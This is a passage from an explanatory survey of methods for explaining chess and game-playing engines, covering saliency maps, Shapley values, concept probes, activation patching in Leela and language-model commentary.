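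The scores also depend on the unit. If the same values were in centipawns, the exponentials would exaggerate every difference, and the knight would score almost 1 and the pawn almost 0. Choosing the unit therefore sets an explanation threshold, even if the programmer doesn't think of it that way.

### What SARFA's tests measured

Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered to that move. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. SARFA's scores separated the important pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, so a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. The AUC stayed the same when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, also propose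 testing explanation methods on chess, because it can supply nearly certain correct answers, which most real-world data lack.

In puzzles where only one move wins, and it wins by force, an expert's reasons and the engine's are likely to involve the same pieces. The result is weaker evidence about quiet moves, where several plans are reasonable and experts could accept reasons that had no influence on the engine.

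In a second test, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles. They solved 57% without a map of important pieces and 72% with SARFA's map. With maps from two earlier methods, they did worse than with no map. They solved 41% when the map was based on the change in the overall evaluation, and 25% when it was based on the change in the chosen move's value. Puri and colleagues write that the last kind of map was marginally better than none, but their own figures contradict this. SARFA's maps highlighted the pieces behind the engine's move, which is normally the solution to a puzzle, so they also served as hints. The test is good evidence that the hints helped, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

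The main chess tests used Stockfish 10, which still had the hand-written evaluation. SARFA also works with neural engines because it needs only a value for each move, and Puri and colleagues give examples from chess and Go. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* applied several other methods of highlighting pieces to a neural evaluator for Breakthrough and found that the more applicable ones gave some insight into which pieces mattered.

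SARFA's map supports the sentence "the bishop move depends on the knight on a4". A player would not accept this as a reason, because it doesn't say that the knight protects the bishop. A program could test for protection by moving the knight to another square that guards b6. But the knight would also attack the rook on a5 from c4, or the queen on c7 from d5, so the test would not isolate the protection. The alternative is a hand-written rule that adds "which protects the bishop" whenever that is true on the board. The addition would be correct, but the engine's values would show only that the knight matters.

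### Sharing the credit between pieces

Measuring each piece's contribution by removing it from the position overcounts when pieces work together. Suppose an evaluator gives White 3 points with piece A alone, 1 point with piece B alone and 6 points with both. Removing A from the full position lowers the score by 5 points, and removing B lowers it by 3. These add up to 8 rather than 6 because the 2 extra points that the pieces are worth together are counted twice.

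Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, solve this by adding the pieces to an empty board in every possible order and averaging how much each piece changes the evaluation when it is added.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B first, then A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Removal can also undercount a piece's contribution. If either of two rooks could stop an enemy pawn, the evaluator might give 3 points for one rook and still only 3 for both. Removing either rook then doesn't change the score, so a comment based on removal would imply that both are useless. Shapley values give each rook 1.5 points.

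The Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they don't show how much of it comes from pieces working together. If a program reports only that A is worth 4 and B is worth 2, a reader can't tell whether the pieces help each other or contribute independently. A coach would probably say that A and B work well together. To say that, a program has to report the shared 2 points separately.

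Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies the method to every piece except the kings. His program converts the engine's score into White's chance of winning and computes, for each piece i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, and the sum runs over every set S of pieces other than the kings and the one being valued. f(S) is White's winning chance with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board. With two pieces, both weights are ½, as in the table. White's chance with only the kings on the board is 0.5, and adding all the pieces' values to this gives the winning chance in the actual position.

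In one of Spinnato's examples, a black rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns, contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while a much freer white rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's. Shannon's count would give each rook 5. In another example, a white pawn on f4 has a value that favors Black, because it blocks White from giving checkmate on several of the reduced boards. Spinnato also compares engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish's evaluation gives a white rook on f6 far more weight than the black queen, while Leela's gives them similar weight.

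The 0.56 is how much the rook raises White's winning chance, averaged over boards with some of these pieces missing. Spinnato warns against reading it as the amount White would lose without the rook. The formula gives the comparison with all the other pieces in place a weight of only 1/n, so with 14 pieces, the actual position determines about 7% of a piece's value. The other 93% comes from boards with at least one other piece missing. A player who asks about the position on the board will find this average hard to use. The f4 pawn's value is hard to use for the same reason, because Black is completely winning in the real position and the missed checkmates occur only on boards that White can't reach.

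Spinnato converts centipawns to winning chances with the Lichess formula, under which the same number of centipawns counts for less when one side is already far ahead. Because of this conversion, a knight's share would depend on what else was on the board even if the engine simply added up fixed piece values. The engine also searches for a tenth of a second on each reduced board, so the values depend on both the network and the search.

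Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because each additional piece doubles the number of boards. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, a calculation that takes around five minutes. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, so it has more than a billion combinations. Spinnato's program samples at most 10,000 boards, and for crowded positions the sample may miss the combinations that matter.

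### Boards that could never occur

Removing one piece at a time and computing Shapley values both depend on scores for altered positions, some of which are illegal. No engine can evaluate a board without a king, so neither SARFA nor Spinnato's program gives the kings a value. In a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet White king move to g1. Spinnato's program can assign values to the other pieces in that position, but not to the king that makes the move.

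Removing an ordinary piece can also create an illegal position. If a black knight shields its king from a white rook and it is White's turn, removing the knight would let White capture the king. Puri and colleagues skip such removals. Spinnato gives Black the turn instead and, if the position is still invalid, assigns a winning chance of 0.5. Both of Spinnato's fixes can distort the result, because the extra turn may let Black escape an attack that the knight was holding off, and assigning 0.5 scores a hopeless position as a draw.

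Legal positions can also be absurd, such as those in which one side has lost its queen and three pawns for nothing. These are rare in serious games, so a network trained mostly on normal positions may score them badly. An explanation then includes the network's errors on boards that have nothing to do with the game. Removing a bishop both takes away its attacks and opens the lines it was blocking. Empty squares have nothing on them to remove, so SARFA can't show the importance of an open file, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge.

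Fritz and Fürnkranz proposed ways to adapt saliency maps to chess in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021). The method in a thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, which makes it possible to rate the king. It did about as well as the best existing methods on 102 puzzles. Moving a piece is a more natural comparison for chess players, who often ask whether a piece would be better elsewhere. However, the rating depends on which other squares the program chooses. A king that looks well placed compared with e4 may look badly placed compared with g1.

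### Networks trained to add up

Developers can train the program to produce separate parts of the score from the start, instead of dividing a finished score. The reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues works with neural networks as well as with tables, because each type of reward can have its own network. The parts are then available without altering any boards.

Suppose the differences between the chosen action and an alternative are +60, +25, −20, +10 and −5, for a total of +70. The minimal sufficient explanation, the kind of shortened list described earlier for BKG's move against Villa, needs only two of these items, +60 and −20. The +60 alone outweighs the drawbacks, which total 25. With only one advantage selected, either drawback would show that the advantage is needed, and the rule is to choose the larger one, −20.

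The explanation therefore includes only the +60 and the −20. A program could output, "This action gains much more from destroying the enemy fort, although it does more damage to a friendly one." Both facts affected the choice. But the reader doesn't learn about the +25, which is larger than the listed drawback, and may think the lead is 40 when it is 70.

These sentences come closer to reasons than those about pieces, because each part has a name and the program chooses by the sum of the parts. But each part is still a prediction. If the network predicts 60 more points from destroying a fort, the explanation doesn't show which features of the map led to that prediction, and the network for that reward is as hard to interpret as any other.

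The named parts can also reveal that a program is choosing actions for the wrong reasons. In the spacecraft simulation, designers had added small rewards for approaching the landing pad and keeping the speed down, to help the program learn. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards almost entirely determined the choices of programs that landed well. Even near the ground, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most, the minimal explanation listed speed and distance.

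This method is poorly suited to chess, because the rules reward only the final result. A designer could add rewards for winning pieces or keeping the king safe, but a program trained on them might then win pieces even when doing so loses the game. Strategy games that award points for different achievements are much more suitable.

### A test on a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built such a game and tested explanations on 124 people without training in AI. The program controlled a tank and chose one of four areas of the map to attack at each decision. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. Six networks estimated six types of reward.

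The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game and the program's actions. Another also saw bars showing the predicted reward of each type, a third saw maps of the objects the networks were most sensitive to, and the last saw both. At each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted the program's action, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. Afterwards they described how the program made its choices.

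People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Most of those who understood that the program was maximizing its total score had seen the bars, while most who noticed that it behaved differently when about to die had seen the maps.

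Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the program predicted penalties for attacking its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training the program sometimes acted at random, so its estimates included penalties for random attacks on allies, which it no longer made. The bars faithfully showed these mistaken estimates, which did affect its choices, and so let people find a flaw that its actions didn't reveal.

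Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some people with both tried to take all the information into account when a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, would have given the right answer. Their group also ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts against 10 in the other three groups combined. In a longer account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) called the combination "far from a panacea". At another decision, however, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. The program's own health was crucial there, which the maps would have shown.

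### Simpler models that imitate the program

Another approach leaves the original evaluator unchanged, trains a readable model to make the same choices, and draws the explanation from that model. Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues use a decision tree in *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*. The tree chooses a move through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board.

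A tic-tac-toe program first played 100 games against a random opponent, which gave 319 positions with the moves the program chose. A second program then evolved small tests of the board, such as whether a square is empty or holds the player's own piece. It started from random tests, changed and recombined them over 50,000 generations, and saved the best one every 50 generations. The tree needed only 21 of the resulting 1,000 tests.

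In one position, the tree checks that the player has the top-left square, that the square below it is neither empty nor the opponent's, and that the bottom-left square is empty. It then plays on the bottom-left square and completes the column. GPT-4o, a language model, translated each test into a question in English. Together, the tests give a good reason for the move, "I have two in this column and the third square is free", but the reader has to work it out from the separate questions.

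For Connect Four, the method produced a tree with 379 tests, and Eberhardinger and colleagues found its paths incomprehensible. Many of the tests examined only one or two squares, and the researchers suggest rewarding tests that cover more of the board and adding operations such as counting pieces. They also chose to imitate a minimax search because its decisions are easier to check than a neural network's. The tic-tac-toe result is therefore a demonstration on an easy case, and they do not report how often the tree's moves match the program's.

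Researchers usually measure a stand-in by counting how often it chooses the same move as the original in positions it was not trained on. For an evaluator that gives scores, they can measure the average difference between the two models' scores, or how often both models score the same one of two positions higher. A larger tree generally agrees with the original more often but is harder to read.

A stand-in can agree with an engine in most positions but still disagree often in the difficult ones. Suppose it chooses the engine's move in 900 of 1,000 test positions, or 90%. In 800 of the 1,000, the move is obvious, such as recapturing a queen, and the stand-in matches the engine in 792. In the other 200, where a player might want an explanation, it matches the engine in only 108, or 54%. When the two disagree, the stand-in's path explains a move that the engine didn't choose.

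A tree can predict an engine's move correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. If a chess engine avoids doubled pawns, and doubled pawns in the training games usually occur next to an open file, a tree could match most of the engine's moves by testing for the open file. Its explanation would be "White avoids opening the file", which has no connection with what the engine computes. To find the error, a researcher would have to construct positions that have each feature without the other and compare the two models on them. Until someone does this, the tree supports only the sentence "a simple rule that usually makes the same choices would make this one because of the open file".

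## Does a neural evaluator use concepts that people have words for?

A decision tree that imitates an engine can match its moves for the wrong reasons, because researchers build the tree only from the moves the engine chose. With a neural evaluator, they can also record the network's calculations. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. If some pattern in the activations corresponds to "the king is exposed", a program might be able to use that pattern to explain a move. Most research on whether such patterns exist uses concept probes.

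### How a concept probe works

A concept probe is a small model that predicts a human concept from a network's activations. Researchers build and test one in five steps:

1. They choose a concept that a program can compute, such as whether White has both bishops, and label many positions with it.
2. They run each position through the trained network and record the activations of one layer.
3. They fit a linear model that predicts the label from these activations. The network itself doesn't change.
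4. They test the model on positions that it hasn't seen.
5. They compare the result with a control, such as a model that receives only the network's input.

The linear model is a weighted sum, like Shannon's evaluator:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here ĉ is the predicted value of the concept, each z is one activation, each w is the probe's weight for that activation, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts this sum into a probability.

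The probe has to be simple because every concept is already implicit in the position on the board. A large, flexible model could work out the concept for itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A layer can't add information about the position either, but it can make some of that information much easier to read. For the largest study of this kind, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose weights that minimize

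average of (ĉ − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| + |b|)

where c is the true value of the concept. The second part penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. The number λ controls how strict this penalty is.

For a concept with many possible values, such as mobility, the probe's score was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score was accuracy on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 80% of the time therefore scores 0.6.

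Each control rules out a different error. If a probe does just as well with the input as with the tenth layer, the first ten layers haven't made the concept any easier to read. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers. Success at that task would have meant that the probes could fit any labels.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network can't have come from imitating human games. The network has 20 layers, with 16,384 activations in each. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of it at intervals over a million training steps and fitted probes to every layer to see when each concept became readable and in which layers.

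They took some of the concepts, including king safety, mobility and threats, from the hand-built evaluation of Stockfish 8. They programmed another 116 themselves, among them forks, pins and pawn structures. The positions came from 100,000 games in a ChessBase archive.

| Concept | Where the probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces of each kind | Everywhere, including the input |
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps on |
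| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | More accurately with each further part of the network |
| Stockfish 8's scores for threats and material imbalance | Best in an early layer of the trained network, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the bishop's color | Poorly, even in the best layer |

The row on checkmate threats suggests that the network computes what the opponent could play next without help from the search. This takes several layers because each step in a layer combines only neighboring squares, and information about a bishop has to travel along its diagonal. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues expect captures by nearby pieces to be readable in earlier layers than captures from across the board.

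The last row matters for explaining bad bishops. Pawns on the bishop's color were central to the rules that Guid and his colleagues obtained from their experts, but the number of these pawns is among the concepts that the probes read worst. AlphaZero may still represent it. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need many activations to count them, and the penalty discourages using many. A few other concepts had scores near zero at every layer and every stage of training.

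Many concepts became readable at about the same time, from around 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a second model to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from the concepts. When they used only piece counts, the fitted piece values were close to the ones beginners learn. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts, material became important at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000.

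Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions by studying 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, and that king safety was the main difference between the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His assessment doesn't depend on the probes' penalty or the choice of layer, so the agreement makes it more likely that the network learned these things in this order.

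### When the label doesn't fit the network

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture the black queen. Often the two sides were halfway through exchanging queens. Stockfish's evaluator can ignore such a capture because its search plays out the exchange before using the score. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for what comes next.

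A poor prediction in these positions doesn't mean that the network has misjudged them, because the label came from an evaluator built for a different purpose. The same problem affects concepts like "threats". Stockfish's value for threats depends both on which threats exist and on how much its programmers thought each was worth, so the probe's score falls if AlphaZero detects the same threats but weights them differently.

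A concept that becomes less readable in the later layers is also hard to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the early layers of another chess network matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers drifted toward what the study calls alien representations. McGrath and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations for the similar decline in AlphaZero. The later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

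The 2025 study also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The probes recognized concepts much less accurately there, which the study attributes to shallow learning in the network. The drop could also come from the probes, if their weights fit the positions they were trained on too closely. Either way, a program that turned the probes' outputs into comments would make more false statements in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

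### Probes for Stockfish and Hex

Stockfish allowed a more direct comparison with hand-written knowledge because for three years it had both a neural evaluator and a hand-built one. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network for concepts and compared its scores with the hand-built evaluator's to identify the main differences. A probe can find a concept such as "king safety" in the network, but only comparing scores can reveal the positions that the two evaluators score differently.

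In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which two stones of the same color have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other and the stones are connected. A player who knows this concept therefore knows exactly which cell to play in response.

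*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on a 9×9 Hex board. The researchers probed its network for concepts such as the bridge, and gave AlphaZero positions in which a player who understood a given concept would choose a particular move. A test for the bridge can place an enemy stone in one of the bridge's two empty cells and record whether the program answers in the other. Concepts for short-term planning near the end of the game were easiest to read in the network's last layers, and concepts for long-term planning were easiest to read in the middle layers. During training, the search began to play according to a concept before the network encoded it.

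That last finding means an explanation should distinguish what the network recognizes from what the complete program can do. Early in training, the program could defend a bridge because its search found the right reply, although a probe found little trace of the concept in the network. It would have been true to say that the program defended the bridge, but not that the network recognized it.

A program that passes every behavioral test may still be using some other pattern that leads to the same moves. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the network, and a correct move shows that the program acts as if it used the concept. To find out whether the program does use it, researchers have to interfere with the calculation.

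### Why a readable concept may have no effect

A small invented evaluator shows how a probe can succeed on a concept that makes no difference to the score. Suppose that one layer has three activations. The first, h₁, is White's lead in pawns, h₂ is the safety of White's king, and h₃ is the number of open files. The next layer calculates

score = h₁ + 0.5 × h₂

Suppose the three activations h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, 2 and 3 in some position, and the score is 2. A probe for open files would be perfectly accurate, since it only has to copy h₃. But if a researcher changes h₃ from 3 to 0, the score is still 2. Changing h₂ to 0 instead lowers the score to 1. A comment that White is better "because of the open files" would therefore be unfaithful, even though the probe is accurate.

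Real networks can easily carry such unused information. Each layer in AlphaZero's network adds its results to a copy of the previous layer's activations, so facts about the board can persist without affecting the move. A probe may also detect a feature that tends to occur with the concept instead of the concept itself, just as the imitating tree could test for an open file instead of doubled pawns. Testing on new positions from similar games doesn't reveal this error, because the two features occur together there too.

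McGrath and colleagues therefore report correlations and make no causal claims. The model that predicts AlphaZero's score from human concepts has the same limitation, since it is also a stand-in for the network. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well probes could read concepts and how important those concepts were. A program that mentioned the most readable concepts first would therefore often put its reasons in the wrong order.

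The obvious test is to change the concept and see whether the move changes. This is difficult on the board because one change alters several things at once. Removing pieces to measure their value has the same problem. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king, where removing the queen also puts the king in check.

Researchers can instead change the activations that seem to encode the concept, without changing the board, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the preferred move changes, the network was using something in those activations. However, the new activations may form a combination that no real position produces, and the later layers may then give meaningless results. If nothing changes, the network may have a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

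### Testing whether Leela looks ahead

The most thorough test of this kind in chess concerns a different sort of concept, the second move the player will make from the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero. The researchers turned off the search, so the network received only the current position, but it still plays at a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

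In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network could have learned that such knight moves are often good without representing the rook move. If it does look ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Leela's network suits this test because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered which move was best. They ran the network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with one square's activations in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. This is called activation patching. If the network then gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information used to choose that move.

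The altered position must be chosen carefully, because a crude change would disturb almost everything in the network. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker version of the network.

They measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. The last column of the table shows how each reduction would change p if it started at 50%.

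| What they changed | Reduction in log odds | Probability after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the square of White's second move (h4 in the example), layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Activations on the most influential of 61 other squares, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| One connection from the square of White's second move to that of the first | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Below 18% |
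| Connections for working out what the piece could do after White's second move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

The 61 other squares exclude the altered piece's square and the destinations of White's two moves. The comparison is demanding because it sets h4 against whichever of the 61 matters most in each puzzle.

The square where patching had the largest effect also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers of the example, it was h6, where the two positions differed. In the middle layers, it was h4, where the rook would give checkmate, and in the late layers, it was g6, where the knight would go. The network seems to compute the later move first and then use it to choose the earlier one.

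The connection in the third row carries information in that direction. It is one of about 1.5 million of its kind, and belongs to a component that lets squares receive information from one another. Setting it to zero did far more damage than setting all the other 4,095 connections in that component to zero. Other components follow the movements of a particular piece. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the ones that would show what the rook could do from h4, without blocking its move there, the network's confidence in the knight move often fell.

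Finally, they trained a probe to predict the destination of White's second move. Given the destination of the first move, it was right 92% of the time. A probe trained in the same way on a network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so most of the information must come from what Leela learned.

Patching shows that the activations on h4 matter, but it replaces everything stored on that square, which could include much more than the rook move. The probe shows that the rook move can be read from those activations, but not that the network uses it. Together with a connection leading from h4 to g6, the two results make "the knight move works because the rook can then give mate on h4" a well-supported explanation of Leela's choice. SARFA scores pieces by removing them, so it could at most have shown that the rook mattered.

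This conclusion applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually because White has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. An annotator that always gave the expected continuation as the network's reason might be wrong in a quiet position.

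### Later work on look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position. Because Leela may consider alternatives, a comment that mentions only the expected line could be as incomplete as one based on a principal variation.

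The network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's middle layers favor the correct move but its final layer chooses another. The researchers repeated the tests from the 2024 study and found that the look-ahead still operates in these puzzles. Preferences that the network learned in training then override its result.

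Suppose a probe detects the checkmate on h4 in such a position, but the network plays a quiet move. The checkmate is a real part of the calculation and may have made the knight move more likely, but it can't be the reason for the quiet move. A faithful comment would say that the network found the winning line but that its general preferences among moves outweighed it. Before a program gives a concept as the reason for a move, it should check that changing the activations affects the move the network chose, and in the direction the comment implies.

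### Teaching concepts that have no names

All these tests start with a concept people can already describe. A network that plays better than any human may also rely on patterns that nobody has a word for, and researchers can't train a probe to detect a concept that no one can label. Several members of the team that probed AlphaZero later searched for such patterns and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

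They used AlphaZero's own search to replace the human labels. For a given position, the search provides a strong line that AlphaZero prefers and weaker lines that it rejects. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the strong line, z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a weak line, and v · z is a weighted sum like the one in a probe. They chose the v with the smallest total weight, so that it would depend on few activations. Such a concept vector picks out something that is present in the good plan and less so in the bad one, without giving it a name.

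Many of these vectors will be useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. For the first filter, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't choose the right moves in positions illustrating a vector's concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. If it didn't improve, they discarded the vector as unteachable. This is sensible, because a pattern that another network can't learn from examples is unlikely to help a person.

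The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from the activations in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games, and kept the vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games. The patterns they kept are probably rarer in human play, but not necessarily new to people, because a strong player may know an idea that hardly ever comes up in recorded games.

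Four leading grandmasters took part in the teaching experiment: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions for each concept. Then they studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations in such positions, and finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

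The result is encouraging, but four players are too few to measure precisely how much they learned. Any strong player might improve after studying a few of AlphaZero's unusual moves, even if the positions had no concept in common. To tell whether the shared concept helped, researchers would need a second group of equally strong players who studied unrelated positions, and very few such players exist.

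The researchers taught the grandmasters with examples because they had no words for the concepts. A player could afterwards describe the idea, perhaps as giving up space to improve a badly placed piece. That description would be the player's interpretation, and it might fit the examples without matching the concept vector. The experiment suggests that when no word fits, an explanation program could instead show two or three other positions in which the network selects a move for the same internal reason.

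### Translating activations into text

Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about another language model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers give no sign of how certain they are, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December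 2026), Lindsey reported that the AI company Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.

These methods describe the activations of language models. The closest attempt with a game network is QUEEN, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). In QUEEN, a language model learns to answer questions about the board from Leela's activations before it learns to explain moves. An ordinary program can check these answers, for example by listing the pieces that attack d5. A correct answer shows that the language model can read the position from the network, but not which facts about the position led Leela to choose its move.

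## How do language models put a game engine's judgement into words?

A language model that can list the pieces attacking d5 still has no information about why an engine ranks one move above another. The text has to draw on some output from the engine, and designs since 2018 differ mainly in which output they use. Researchers have tried scores, one-word verdicts, lists of concepts, the engine's best line and its activations. The language model fills in the rest from patterns in the chess writing it was trained on, and a reader usually can't tell which parts came from the engine.

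### Learning from forum comments

Much of this work draws on GameKnot, an online chess forum where users annotate games. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) reports that Jhamtani and colleagues collected 11,578 annotated games from the forum in 2018, with about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments. They trained a neural text generator on these pairs and gave it threats and scores from a separate engine as extra input.

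Zang and colleagues argued that a good commentator has to be able to play, so they built a neural engine into their commentary program. The engine passes its internal description of the board to the text generator. For a comment that compares moves, it also passes the move played and the move it rates best. For a comment on plans, it plays several moves against itself and passes those moves.

The researchers trained the engine to play first, and then trained it together with the generator. Training reduces three penalties:

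−log p(M | B) + (v − v′)² − log p(Y | B, M)

Here B is the board, M the move in the game record, v the engine's estimate of the winning chances, v′ the true value, and Y the comment that a forum user wrote. The first two terms improve the engine's play, and the third makes the user's comment more likely. The third term also changes the engine, because it shifts the engine's description of the board toward whatever helps to predict comments. The engine used to generate comments is therefore slightly different from the one that learned to play. Each comment is also about a move that a person played, not one the engine chose, and the generator learns what people write about such moves.

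Ten workers who were good at chess rated 150 examples on a scale of 1 to 5, with two workers for each example.

| Source of the comment | Accuracy | Insight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Templates | 4.03 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| Commentator with built-in engine | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

The templates, partly inspired by the tutor of Sadikov and colleagues, were the most accurate but offered the least insight. Forum users scored only 3.88 for accuracy, so a program that imitated them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. Zang and colleagues also compared two versions that differed only in the strength of the engine. The version with the stronger engine scored 3.49 overall and the other scored 3.30. The difference is small, but it suggests that the engine affects the text.

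### A verdict and a better move

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, kept the engine separate from the language model and connected the two through labels called tags. During training, extraction models derive the tags from the comments. For example, they would reduce a forum user's comment "A mistake, knight to e5 was stronger" to the tags "mistake" and "Ne5". The language model learns to write the comment from the board, the move and the tags.

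When the system comments on a new move, Leela supplies the tags. The system compares the winning probability after Leela's best move with the probability after the move played. If these are 0.62 and 0.50, the loss is 0.12, which counts as a mistake under the ranges that Lee and colleagues took from Chess.com. The system then uses Leela's best move as the suggested alternative.

The tags contain the engine's verdict but no reason for it, so the model's reasons come from patterns in forum comments. One published example begins with an exclamation mark, the symbol for a good move, which matched Leela's evaluation. The comment then gives a false reason, that White can't move a rook on the open file. A reader who confirms the verdict with an engine may well trust the reason too.

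Lee and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the tagged system with three others, using 100 short sequences of moves for each comparison. The table shows how often at least two of three workers preferred the tagged system.

| Compared with | Descriptions | Verdicts | Comparisons of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the board, move or tags | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| The same model with the board and move but no tags | 59% | 55% | 54% |
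| The 2018 system by Jhamtani and colleagues | 72% | 75% | 72% |

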